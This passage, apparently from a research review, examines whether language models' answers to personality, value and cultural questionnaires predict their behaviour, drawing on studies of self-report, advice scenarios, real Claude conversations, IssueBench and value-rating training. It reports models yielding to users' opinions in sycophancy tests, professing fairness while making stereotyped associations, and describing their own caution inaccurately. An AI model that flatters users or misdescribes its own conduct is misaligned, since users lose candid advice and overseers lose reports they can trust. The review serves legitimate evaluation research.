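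These scales are excellent by the usual standards. Their internal consistency (alpha) was at least 0.93, far above the 0.70 threshold that three of Hofstede's scales failed to reach in people. Scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or higher with scores from the last 15.

To measure behavior, Contreras sent every model 20 casual user messages, including a request for restaurant recommendations, and collected five replies to each, for a total of 2,500. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these replies on the five habits. Three LLM judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rated the full set, except that no judge rated replies from its own developer's models.

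| Habit | Self-report and people | The same, corrected for noise | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.18 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

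The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. By the conversion used for people, if two models were compared, the one with the higher self-report score would also get the higher human rating about 53% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored as much less guarded than the average model on self-report, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick scored as slightly less guarded than average on self-report, but people rated it much more guarded.

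Noisy ratings don't explain the result. People agreed only modestly about single replies, but each model's score averaged about 37 ratings, and these averages correlated well with the LLM judges' averages. Guardedness ratings were the most reliable of the five, at 0.62. Observers could therefore tell cautious models from less cautious ones, but the models' descriptions of themselves did not reflect that difference.

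The small number of models is a more serious limit. With 25 models, the correlation for a single habit has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 in either direction, and Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Several of the models also come from the same developer and share training methods, so they are not 25 independent cases. The study can't rule out a moderate correlation for any one habit, though it does rule out a moderate average correlation across habits.

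Most of the 20 messages may have given a model little reason to show a particular habit. A request for a restaurant tip, for example, hardly tests caution. When each habit was judged only on the four messages meant to bring it out, the correlation between self-report and human ratings averaged 0.01 across the five habits. It was 0.35 for guardedness and −0.42 for responsiveness, but with only six to nine ratings per model, neither figure means much. A larger set of messages that call for caution might still show that models' reports of their own guardedness are partly accurate.

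### The exception for verbosity

Self-reported verbosity correlated 0.40 with human ratings, which is 71% of the highest value that the noise in the ratings allowed. The self-reports apparently did not reflect the length of replies, since they correlated only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. They correlated 0.35 with the number of unrequested offers to do more, which fits the questionnaire because it has items on extras such as preambles and closing offers. Human raters seem to have noticed those extras as well as the length.

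Among people, self-descriptions agree best with other people's judgments when a trait is easy to observe and not strongly good or bad. Contreras considers whether visibility explains why models describe their verbosity better than their guardedness, but both traits were visible. Contreras suggests that post-training attaches more approval to caution than to elaboration, so models call themselves careful however they act. This hypothesis is untested, and Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't fit it well, because it described itself as much less guarded than people found it.

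The exception for verbosity may also be partly luck. The correlation's confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. If self-report had no connection to behavior, at least one of five independent correlations across 25 models would reach 0.40 about 11% of the time. However, the correlation was positive within 13 of the 20 messages taken separately, with an average of 0.22 that would rarely occur by chance.

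### When LLM judges side with the questionnaire

Questionnaire scores for responsiveness correlated 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings of the replies but only 0.18 with people's ratings, so the questionnaire seemed to predict responsiveness only when LLMs judged it. The LLM judges partly agreed with people, with a correlation of 0.59 between their ratings.

The judges' ratings of responsiveness correlated 0.67 with self-report even after Contreras statistically removed the effects of length, formatting and exclamation marks. These controls matter because the judges could have been biased toward long or heavily formatted answers. Their verbosity ratings correlated 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The remaining correlation between responsiveness ratings and self-report may arise because the judges and tested models learned similar standards for how a helpful assistant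 sounds. A model that learned these standards well would describe itself accordingly, and a judge would rate the same style highly, while people looked for something else.

The evidence for such a shared standard is only suggestive. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is statistically significant in a single test (p = 0.04), but would not be after correcting for tests of five habits. The human averages are also noisier, because people rated only 300 replies while the judges rated all of them. If the judges' averages had no noise, the human reliability of 0.47 would reduce a correlation of 0.53 to 0.53 × √0.47 = 0.36, so noise could account for up to half of the gap.

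A researcher who had used only LLM judges would have concluded that the responsiveness scale predicts behavior well. Adding more LLM judges would not reveal the mistake if they all applied the same standard, so Contreras recommends checking their ratings against human ratings. The risk is smaller when a judge only has to decide which side an essay takes. GPT-4 and human readers almost always agreed on that in the Political Compass experiment.

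### Advice in scenarios built from the statements

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) argues more broadly that many studies in this area use behavioral tasks that nobody has independently shown to measure the trait in question, or tasks that are nearly questionnaires themselves. If a card game has little to do with how cautious a chatbot is, a questionnaire's failure to predict how the chatbot plays isn't evidence against the questionnaire.

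*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) addressed the first half of this complaint by deriving its scenarios from questionnaire statements. The researchers took 155 statements from published questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded them as advice. For example, a statement about trying to see the other person's side when upset became advice to do so. Gemini 3 turned each statement into 16 scenarios, each a request for advice with two possible actions, one that follows the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every scenario, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three accepted.

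Twenty-five models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, answered each request 20 times in their own words. An LLM judge identified the action each response recommended, and its labels matched the researchers' in all 100 cases they checked. Ten people per scenario also chose the action they preferred. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their work schedule or savings. Everyone who rated it preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking. Some frontier models recommended the opposite of what people preferred in 15% to 20% of the scenarios where at least 80% of people agreed.

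Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' advice with their self-reports using only scenarios where fewer than 70% of people agreed on what to do. When nearly everyone prefers one action, a model's advice may reflect the facts of the case more than the model's general leaning. All 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

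That contrast is less informative than it sounds, because the middle of a rating scale does not correspond to 50% of scenarios. How often a model recommends the impulsive action also depends on how attractive the scenario makes it. Comparing models with each other avoids this problem, since they all faced the same scenarios. In that comparison, questionnaire scores often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait. Individual models also did not consistently follow the statements they had endorsed most strongly. For several traits, the trend was reversed. The researchers plot these patterns but give no correlations, so it is unclear whether the link is weaker or stronger than the 0.09 that Contreras found.

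The models also gave such similar advice that they are hard to rank, and even an accurate questionnaire would have had few differences to predict. Where people were evenly divided, a single model's repeated answers favored the same action more than 91% of the time on average. Agreement among ten models of different families never fell below 83%.

These scenarios are closer to ordinary use than a card game, but the models still had to recommend exactly one of the two actions, in at most two sentences, because most of them had hedged in early trials. The results therefore describe how the models answer when a user insists on a clear answer.

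### Intentions stated just before acting

Kocielnik and colleagues changed the questions and the timing. They adapted the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts an act from people's intentions and attitudes toward it, and compared it with the Big Five in 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The tasks were the card game and tests of sycophancy, honesty (how a model reports and revises its confidence in factual answers) and implicit bias (whether it links social groups with stereotyped words).

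Each set of specific questions described a policy. Before the card game, for example, the researchers asked a model how far it intended to follow a loss-averse policy or, in other runs, a gain-seeking one. They then scored how closely its play matched that policy. They never told the model to follow the policy or to be consistent. They ran each model about 54 times per task, calculated the correlations across each model's runs, and then averaged them over models.

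| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The figure for honesty uses the model's attitude to the policy, and the others use its intention. Across the first three tasks, which involve deliberate choices, the average correlation within one conversation was 0.40, close to the 0.47 usually quoted for people's intentions. Including implicit bias lowers the average to 0.25, but the researchers left it out because the theory covers only behavior under deliberate control. Under the same conditions, the Big Five trait that best predicted behavior in each of the three tasks had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.07.

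The choice of instrument matters. The second column, where the questions and the task were in separate conversations, is more relevant to an auditor because users don't start their conversations by giving the assistant a questionnaire. In that column, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive link between answers and behavior.

### A common cause or an earlier answer

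Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's answers might match its behavior. One is a common cause, in which training has left the model with a stable tendency that shapes both. The other is priming, in which the questions and answers are still in the conversation when the model acts and influence what it does next. Running the questionnaire and the behavioral task in separate conversations removes the priming but leaves any common cause in place.

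Priming clearly affected sycophancy. With no questionnaire, the models gave in to the user's opinion 55% of the time. They gave in 43% of the time after questions about deferring when uncertain, and practically never after questions about a policy of independent judgment, even though they answered the two sets of questions fairly similarly. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which contains no policy, reduced the rate to 17%. An auditor who asked about sycophancy and tested it in the same conversation would therefore change the behavior being tested, and probably make the model look less sycophantic than users would find it.

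Honesty is the best candidate for a common cause, because most of the correlation remained after the separation. However, a few models account for most of that correlation. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven of the other eight were at 0.15 or below. The researchers call the case provisional, partly because the two honesty policies are not opposites, so one of their checks doesn't apply.

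For implicit bias, the remaining correlation was negative. The more strongly a model endorsed the policy it had been asked about, the less its behavior matched that policy. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who show a prejudice more when they try hard to suppress it. The scoring suggests a simpler explanation. The models made stereotyped associations whichever policy the questions described, and such behavior scores low against a policy of avoiding bias and high against a policy of giving quick, intuitive answers. If models endorse avoiding bias more strongly than answering intuitively, the correlation will be negative even if their intentions have no effect on their associations. When the researchers compared changes in the raw bias scores between matched runs, the correlation was slightly positive (0.16). Auditing bias by questionnaire is still risky, because the models professed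 fairness but made stereotyped associations.

Persona prompts that gave the models 30 different characters to play made their answers more repeatable from one conversation to the next. However, none of the nine models that lacked a positive link between questionnaire answers and rated behavior gained one.

Kocielnik and colleagues nevertheless suggest that self-reports could help in choosing between models. Their comparison across models offers little support for this. They tested seven relations between a model's average answer and its average behavior, and only the one for intentions in the card game was clearly different from zero. The comparison covered eleven models, which is too few to settle the question.

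### From habits to values

The results for habits don't transfer directly to value surveys, because a model can give an opinion, such as rating abortion as justifiable, without being able to describe its own habits accurately. A model that calls itself concise but writes three-page answers has described itself wrongly, but that doesn't prove its opinions are unrelated to its advice.

On the other hand, value questions are more general than most of the questions in these studies. A statement that people should think before acting is much closer to advice about a flash sale than a general rating of abortion is to advice for a particular pregnant woman. If general questions predict specific acts poorly in models, as they do in people, value surveys should predict behavior less well than the questionnaires in these studies.

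*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examines tests of sexism, racism and moral concerns, which are closer to values than habits are. The models' scores on different tests were related roughly as theory predicts. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47. But the correlations between scores for sexism, racism and concern with moral purity and the models' behavior in related tasks were negative or weakly positive. Answers about attitudes, like answers about habits, can therefore relate to one another in sensible ways and still fail to predict behavior.

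None of this tests a cultural alignment score directly. To do that, researchers could rank a few dozen models by how closely their survey answers match a country's, then have people from that country rate the models' replies to requests for advice without knowing which model wrote each one.

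## Values measured in real conversations and user-written prompts

Records of real use show what people ask a model for and how it replies, usually without anyone asking about its values. But the researcher gives up control of the topics to users, and someone has to decide which parts of a reply express a value.

### Values in 308,210 conversations with Claude

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used a random sample of 700,000 Claude conversations from about a week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model removed conversations in which the replies relied mainly on facts, leaving 308,210 that required more interpretation. People checked a sample and found the sorting 94% accurate.

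Huang and colleagues define a value as any consideration about what is good or right that appears to influence a reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and named the values in the assistant's replies, looking for places where the assistant supported the user's values, introduced considerations of its own, or redirected the request. For example, if a user complains that her job is not the one she was hired for, a suggestion to reshape the role might be labeled "personal agency", while a suggestion to use the job to learn new skills might be labeled "professional growth". The model recorded users' values only when they stated them outright. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations, and software dropped any label found in only one or a few of them.

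The result was 3,307 different values for Claude and 2,483 for users. Claude's most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). These five made up nearly a quarter of all the labels for Claude, while three quarters of its values each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. Some of the rare labels, such as "dominance" and "amorality", helped identify conversations in which users may have got around Claude's safeguards.

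Values also varied with the task. Relationship advice brought out "healthy boundaries", controversial historical events "historical accuracy", and technology ethics "human agency". To find such links, Huang and colleagues calculated a residual for each pair of value and task:

r = (O − E) / √(E · (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂))

O is how often the task and the value occur together, E is how often they would if they were unrelated, and p₁ and p₂ are their shares of all labels. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 labels come from relationship advice and 100 are "healthy boundaries". If the two were unrelated, they would be expected to coincide twice. If they coincide 30 times, the residual is 28/√(2 × 0.98 × 0.99), or about 20, far above the study's significance threshold of 4.33. With ten times as many labels in the same proportions, it would be about 64. A large residual is therefore strong evidence of a link,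 but the value may still be uncommon in that task. Here it makes up only 15% of the labels in relationship advice.

The values Claude expressed also depended on the user's. Claude supported the user's values in 42.7% of conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. When the user had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one in 20.1% of supportive exchanges, compared with 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is appropriate or sycophantic. It may often just reflect the task. For example, users expressed "authenticity" most often when they wanted marketing content, fiction or career materials, and writing an authentic-sounding advertisement on request does not show that a model would put authenticity first elsewhere.

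### Separating the model from its users

Two models could differ in such data because people use them for different things. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, from July 2026, statistically controls for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. It covers 309,815 conversations, divided equally among three models and 20 languages. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339 and had Claude mark each one as present or absent. They then looked for values that tend to occur together and found four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigor, depth versus brevity, and candor versus execution.

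Opus 4.7 was the most cautious of the three models, at 0.24 standard deviations from the average conversation, and Sonnet 4.6 was the most deferential, at 0.14 in the other direction. If the conversations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time, so a user could easily miss the difference in a single chat.

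Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. Two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore get different impressions of its quality. Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences or how much of the variation is desirable. People who write in different languages may also differ in ways the controls miss. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, and a test on 800 conversations translated into eight languages did not rule out a language bias in its judgments. The four axes account for only about 15% of the variation left after the controls.

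Researchers can avoid the problem of models having different users by sending every model the same prompts. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) built such prompts from 1.77 million opening messages in five collections of real conversations. The team identified 212 political issues that users had raised and 3,916 ways they had asked for help with writing. Annotators replaced the issue in each request with a placeholder and kept the user's spelling, as in "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". Each issue has neutral, positive and negative versions, which gives 212 × 3,916 × 3 = 2,490,576 prompts.

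In November 2024, the researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, on 1,000 of the templates, with five replies per prompt. Llama 3.1 70B classified each reply as only positive, mostly positive, neutral, mostly negative, only negative or a refusal. It sometimes confused "only" with "mostly", but almost never mistook a positive reply for a negative one.

A model had a consistent stance on an issue if at least half of its texts fell into one category. Every model had one on at least 70% of the neutrally worded issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues, and it was neutral on 69 of these and leaned one way on the other 111. Its texts were almost always neutral on the ethics of abortion but favorable to gender-inclusive language and to cutting carbon emissions, which also divide Americans. The threshold of one half is lenient, since up to half of the texts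 could fall into other categories. But it can also miss a consistent lean, because a model with 45% of its texts "only positive" and 45% "mostly positive" would have no consistent stance.

The models were also very similar to one another. They differed most clearly on two issues about Chinese politics, where Qwen 2.5 72B, developed in China, was less critical than the others. GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote positively on 167 issues when asked for a positive stance and negatively on 197 when asked for a negative one, though it often mentioned the opposing view. Getting it to take the opposite stance was harder on issues where its default stance was stronger.

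These results show that a model can have a stable political lean in free text across a thousand differently worded requests, even when the prompts offer no answer options and don't ask for a stance. They describe models from 2024, and they don't show whether the lean matches the models' survey answers, because the experiment had no survey condition. The prompts are also less natural than the originals. One user had asked for a *positive* poem about Donald Trump's indictment, and the annotators removed the request for positivity along with the topic. IssueBench therefore measures what models write when users leave the stance open, although many users specify one.

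### Whether helpfulness counts as a value

Helpfulness tops the list in *Values in the Wild* partly because of how the paper defines values. Its instructions count helping users achieve their own values as expressing a value, and nearly every reply tries to help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found at least one value in 98.6% of the conversations. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) gives its LLM judge a very similar instruction. By this standard, a neat, polite résumé edit can express professionalism and clarity. These labels describe the reply fairly but don't help predict whether the model would put a pregnant user's wishes above her sister's religious objections.

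Yao and colleagues treat helpfulness as separate from values. They analyzed conversations about values or controversial topics from PRISM, a dataset in which people chose between replies from different models and explained their choices. Even in these conversations, people cited agreement with the reply's values in only 11.4% of explanations. They cited helpfulness in 55.7%, factual accuracy in 29.5% and fluency in 17.4%, and could give several reasons in one explanation.

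Yao and colleagues divided the pairs of replies into four equal groups by how much the values they expressed differed. From the most similar group to the most different, 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4% of users' explanations mentioned values. If values had driven the choices, this share should have risen as the difference grew. Training a model on such choices would therefore teach it mostly to give replies that people find useful and accurate, and perhaps very little about people's values.

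The 11.4% probably understates the role of values. It includes only explanations that mention them explicitly, and people answering open questions often leave out what seems obvious. Someone who dislikes the moral tone of a reply may just call it unhelpful. An LLM classifier sorted the explanations, so its mistakes also affect the percentages.

### How far to trust the reader

Human reviewers judged that the values extracted for *Values in the Wild* accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. This is reassuring, but agreeing that a suggested label fits is easier than arriving at the same one independently. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness in Claude's replies. LLM judges don't always agree with people about how a model behaves, as the ratings of responsiveness in the previous section showed.

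Small differences in the instructions can change how often a model finds user values in conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found them in 45.1% of conversations when it listed only values that users had stated explicitly, and in 64.3% when it classified how the assistant responded to the user's values.

In 2026, Anthropic let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit METR each study about 250,000 conversations. The groups wrote questions about the conversations, Claude answered them, and the groups saw only summaries. Early results from Oxford suggest that users were more positive when Claude was warmer, though a correlation can't show which came first. Badly worded questions can produce misleading categories, and these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns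 that a model required to judge every conversation will always find something. For example, a model asked about users' attitudes to running might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes exercise. The appendix adds that the published accuracy figures for the tool used to analyze the conversations cover how well it identifies topics, not how well it judges Claude's behavior.

Outsiders have few ways to check a company's findings. Guo, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, quotes a Stanford researcher who says there is no independent source to corroborate what the companies publish. Researchers can read public collections such as WildChat, but these contain more casual use than Claude's ordinary traffic. A private service may be easier to study closely. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) started from 16,908 sessions with a career-counseling chatbot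 and qualitatively coded 593 ethically sensitive replies. However, the values that matter in career advice may not matter elsewhere.

### The same answer for different reasons

Readers cannot always infer the values behind a reply, however carefully they read, because people with different values can reach similar conclusions. Yao and colleagues reduced people's written answers to their conclusions and looked for pairs with similar conclusions but different value rankings. In one pair, both participants wanted media companies held responsible for misinformation, one for the sake of accuracy and the other for public order. These examples show that such pairs exist but not how common they are.

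In a second test, an LLM judge compared each answer with the ranking of values its writer had given. The judge found the answer compatible with the ranking in 95.3% of cases, but found that it clearly showed the ranked order in only 34.9%. When the researchers made the ranking wrong by swapping its top two values, the judge still found the answer compatible with it in 84.5% of cases. Most answers therefore revealed little about which of two relevant values the writer put first. If this also holds for models, a list of the values in a conversation is much better evidence of which considerations came up than of how the model ranks them.

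### Testing replies against people's own value scores

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) link texts to values through people's questionnaire scores, instead of having a judge decide which values each text expresses. They took 104 questions from chatbot logs, a Reddit forum and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. An average of 46 people rated each reply for how similar it was to their own thoughts, and they also completed a 21-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values. A reply became a test item for benevolence, for example, if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the raters' benevolence scores.

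This standard is stricter than asking whether a text sounds benevolent. The researchers ran the same check on samples from two older datasets and found that only 5% and 10% of the items matched their original value labels. When GPT-4o was asked to write replies expressing a particular value, only 11.25% of them did so.

The researchers then asked 44 models to rate how similar the replies were to their own thoughts. Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on power, achievement and tradition. Han and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier research, so using realistic questions and validated items did not produce a noticeably different ranking.

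The agreement is weaker support for questionnaires than it seems, because the models again rated listed texts and described themselves rather than writing their own replies. In the experiment by Chetvergov and colleagues, ratings of ready-made responses matched free text only moderately. The items were also chosen against a questionnaire, so the test shares that questionnaire's weaknesses. Some items may also have qualified by chance. With 46 raters, an unrelated reply and value would have a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction about 4% of the time. Across 520 replies and ten values, that would give about 220 false links, compared with the 549 the researchers found.

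### From conversations to national averages

Researchers can learn things from real conversations that a survey can't record, such as whether a model warns about a risk unprompted, which considerations it raises when asked for relationship advice, and how often users encounter these behaviors. They can also find rare failures that nobody thought to test for. Survey answers are easier to compare, because everyone answers the same question on the same scale. Most labels from real conversations have no counterpart in surveys. For example, the World Values Survey has no national average for thoroughness in editing a résumé, and none of Anthropic's four axes corresponds to an axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

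In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) selected 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries differ widely and rewrote each as a request for advice, so that free-text replies could be compared with national data. The question about homosexuality became a message from a father whose 19-year-old son has just come out, and the one about abortion became a message from a woman with an unplanned pregnancy. Claude Sonnet 4 answered, and an LLM judge placed each reply on the original survey scale. A person independently coded 40 of the replies, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of only 0.175 points.

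That agreement shows that two readers can apply the scale consistently, but it doesn't show that a score means the same thing as a survey answer. A reply that urges the father to support his son may reflect concern for the family's relationships rather than a view on whether homosexuality is justifiable. The judge also scored every reply, including the 5.3% it classified as evenly balanced and the 3.5% that deferred to the user's values or culture, so a balanced reply in the middle of the scale looks like a moderate opinion. Because Pourdavood wrote the requests himself, the results don't show how often users ask such questions.

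Röttger and colleagues compared models' texts on 20 American issues with voters' answers on a website. They scored each model by subtracting its share of negative texts from its share of positive ones, and scored voters the same way from their "no" and "yes" answers. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 issues. But the voters were volunteers, and their score measures how many people hold each view, while a model's score measures how its texts vary across prompts and repeated runs. A model could get the same score as a divided electorate by supporting one side in poems and the other in essays.

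A direct comparison would need people from representative national samples to answer the same requests as the model, and the same readers to code both sets of answers. The written answers in the Re³Culture dataset do not meet these conditions, partly because each participant chose which questions to answer.

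## Whether raising a survey score changes behavior

Comparing a model's survey answers with its behavior doesn't show whether changing the answers would also change the behavior. A developer who wants an assistant to suit users in Jordan could prompt or train it until its answers resemble those of Jordanians, but the rest of its behavior may stay the same. To find out, researchers have to raise the survey score and then test the model on something else. A model that improves only on the questions they used may have learned nothing but those answers. If it also improves on other survey questions, it has learned something more general about answering surveys, but researchers still need to test its advice, essays and decisions separately.

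### Telling a model which country to answer for

Cultural prompting is the easiest intervention, but its effect is uneven even on survey answers. Khan and colleagues told five models to answer 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA as people from each of 15 countries would. They tried a standard cultural prompt, adapted from AlKhamissi and colleagues, and an optimized one. They used software to improve the optimized prompt's instructions and choose its example answers based on half of the questions, then tested it on the other half.

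They turned each set of answers into a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and measured the straight-line distance between lists. With the standard prompt, the average distance between a model and a country was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. With the optimized prompt, it was 1.94 times. The best single model's ratios were 5.66 and 1.38. By this measure, a country's answers were closer on average to another country's answers than to those of a model imitating its people.

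The ratio of 6.14 is doubtful. Khan and colleagues put the standard deviation between these countries at 0.114, so two countries typically differ by about 0.16 on a question. Six times that is almost the full length of the scale. A model that answered at random would have a ratio of about 2.5, and a model that ignores the prompt shouldn't do much worse than that, so an error in coding the answers, such as a reversed scale, may have inflated the figure. The ratio of 1.94 is more plausible but still poor. Even a low ratio wouldn't prove that the prompt worked, because giving the 15-country average for every country would score about 0.7.

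### Prompts optimized for the map

Software can also optimize a prompt for the cultural alignment score. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, using five open models and the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. A second language model proposed instructions. The model under test answered the questions for a set of countries with each version, and the software kept the version that placed its answers closest to the countries' real positions on the map. The researchers optimized on 80% of the countries and tested on the other 20%, rotating the groups so that each country was in the test group once.

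| Model | No country named | "You are a citizen of..." | Best optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The numbers are average distances from the countries on the map. Naming the country in a one-sentence prompt reduced the distance for every model, and the best optimizer reduced it further for all but Llama 3.3, which did better with the one-sentence prompt. For Gemma 3 and the two GPT-OSS models, the three weaker optimizer settings were barely better than that prompt, or no better. The distance fell most for countries far from a model's default answers. With GPT-OSS 120B, it fell by 4.29 for Jordan and by 0.14 for the US.

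The prompt was tested on new countries but with the same ten questions used to optimize it, so it may have improved the model's answers to those questions and no others. Eren and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter distance on the map doesn't necessarily mean culturally appropriate behavior in open-ended text, long conversations or decision support. They suggest testing the prompts on tasks such as summarizing policy documents and categorizing the positions of different groups.

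Yao and colleagues' Re³Culture dataset contains both questionnaire responses and written answers from its participants. Telling models to play a member of the culture, or a person with particular demographic traits, brought the models' Schwartz profiles closer to the participants', but a random subset of the participants was still much closer to the full group than the models were. Yao and colleagues report that Hofstede's module and the open-ended answers support the same conclusion.

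The simulated people also differed less from one another than the real ones did. They resembled adults under 45 more than older adults, and in nearly every culture they were closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what participants themselves valued. A cultural prompt may move a model toward a country's popular image, which the country's own people partly share but may not live by.

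Prompting is a weak test of the link between scores and behavior because the prompt is present for both the survey and the essay, and can change each separately. A model might reproduce how Jordanians answer a question about religion and also imitate a Jordanian columnist, without either ability depending on the other.

### Training on ratings alone

Training changes the model itself, so researchers can leave the survey and any mention of a value out of the later test. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) used this approach to test whether training on survey ratings alone can change the judgments of three open models: Falcon3 7B, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

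They began with 594 statements that express Schwartz's ten values. One statement for achievement, for example, describes someone who likes to aim high and works hard to get there. They combined the statements with differently worded requests for a rating from 1 to 6, which gave 16,000 prompts. Each model rated every statement, and its most frequent rating became the baseline for that statement.

To lower the achievement score, the researchers changed the ratings of all achievement statements to 1 and kept the baseline ratings for the other nine values. They then trained the model to give these ratings. Repeating this for each value produced ten versions of each model. The training answers were single digits, with no arguments, advice or decisions.

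The control was a version of each model trained on the same prompts with all ratings at baseline. It was needed to separate the effect of the changed ratings from the effect of the training format, since training a chat model on thousands of one-digit answers might change how it judges situations, whatever the digits are.

The training carried over to survey statements that the models had not seen. Ratings for the lowered value fell by an average of 2.26 points for Falcon3, 2.39 for LLaMA and 2.57 for Qwen3, while ratings for the other values changed by 0.31, 0.56 and 0.18 points. This was a fairly easy test, because the new statements came with the same kinds of rating requests as the old ones.

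### Verdicts on Reddit posts

The harder test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the poster recently got out of debt and refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. GPT-4o labeled each post with the main value at stake and the verdicts expected from someone who holds that value strongly and someone who holds it weakly. The value in this example is security, so someone who cares a lot about it should side with the poster, and someone who cares little should side with the friend. Two people checked 290 posts and found the labels mostly reasonable, with average scores of 4.1 out of 5 for the value and 4.4 for the verdicts.

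For each post, Nie and colleagues computed the probability that a model gives to three fixed verdicts: the poster is at fault, is not at fault, or neutral. They compared each trained version with the control:

gain = Δp(weak) − Δp(strong) + 0.5 · Δp(other)

Δp is the change in a verdict's probability. "Weak" and "strong" are the verdicts expected from people who hold the value weakly or strongly, and "other" is the remaining verdict. If training moves 10 percentage points from the strong verdict to the weak one, the gain is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, or 20%. Moving 10 points from the strong verdict to the other one gives 15%, so the percentages look larger than the shifts in probability behind them.

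| Lowered value | Falcon3 7B | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5% | 25.6% | 8.7% |
| Achievement | 13.7% | 19.2% | 39.6% |
| Security | 10.6% | 12.4% | 60.7% |
| Benevolence | 3.5% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Universalism | 3.6% | 8.2% | 14.6% |
| Power | −0.9% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Conformity | −3.6% | −2.4% | −3.0% |
| Average, weighted by posts | 5.1% | 10.6% | 18.5% |

The table leaves out stimulation, hedonism and tradition, which had too few posts. If all the probability had moved directly from the strong verdict to the weak one, the averages would correspond to shifts of about 2.5, 5 and 9 percentage points. Excluding security would lower Qwen3's average to 9.5%, slightly below LLaMA's.

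These results are good evidence that training on digits can change how a model judges a described situation. They are weaker evidence about what it would write to the poster, because the model never wrote a reply and the probabilities of fixed answers can differ from what a model writes, as the experiments with answer letters showed. Each gain is also measured only on posts labeled with the trained value. If lowering security made a model harsher on everyone, it would side with the friend in the loan example without caring any less about financial safety. The control rules out effects of the format, but not a general shift like this caused by the new ratings.

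Raising a value worked less well than lowering it. Setting a value's ratings to 6 produced average changes of −0.6%, −3.6% and −2.1%, where a negative number is now the intended direction. The models already rated most values highly, so there was little room to raise them. Two other methods that used the same statements had almost no effect in the intended direction: preference training, in which the model learns to favor one text over another, and altering the model's internal states while it answers.

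### Why conformity did not transfer

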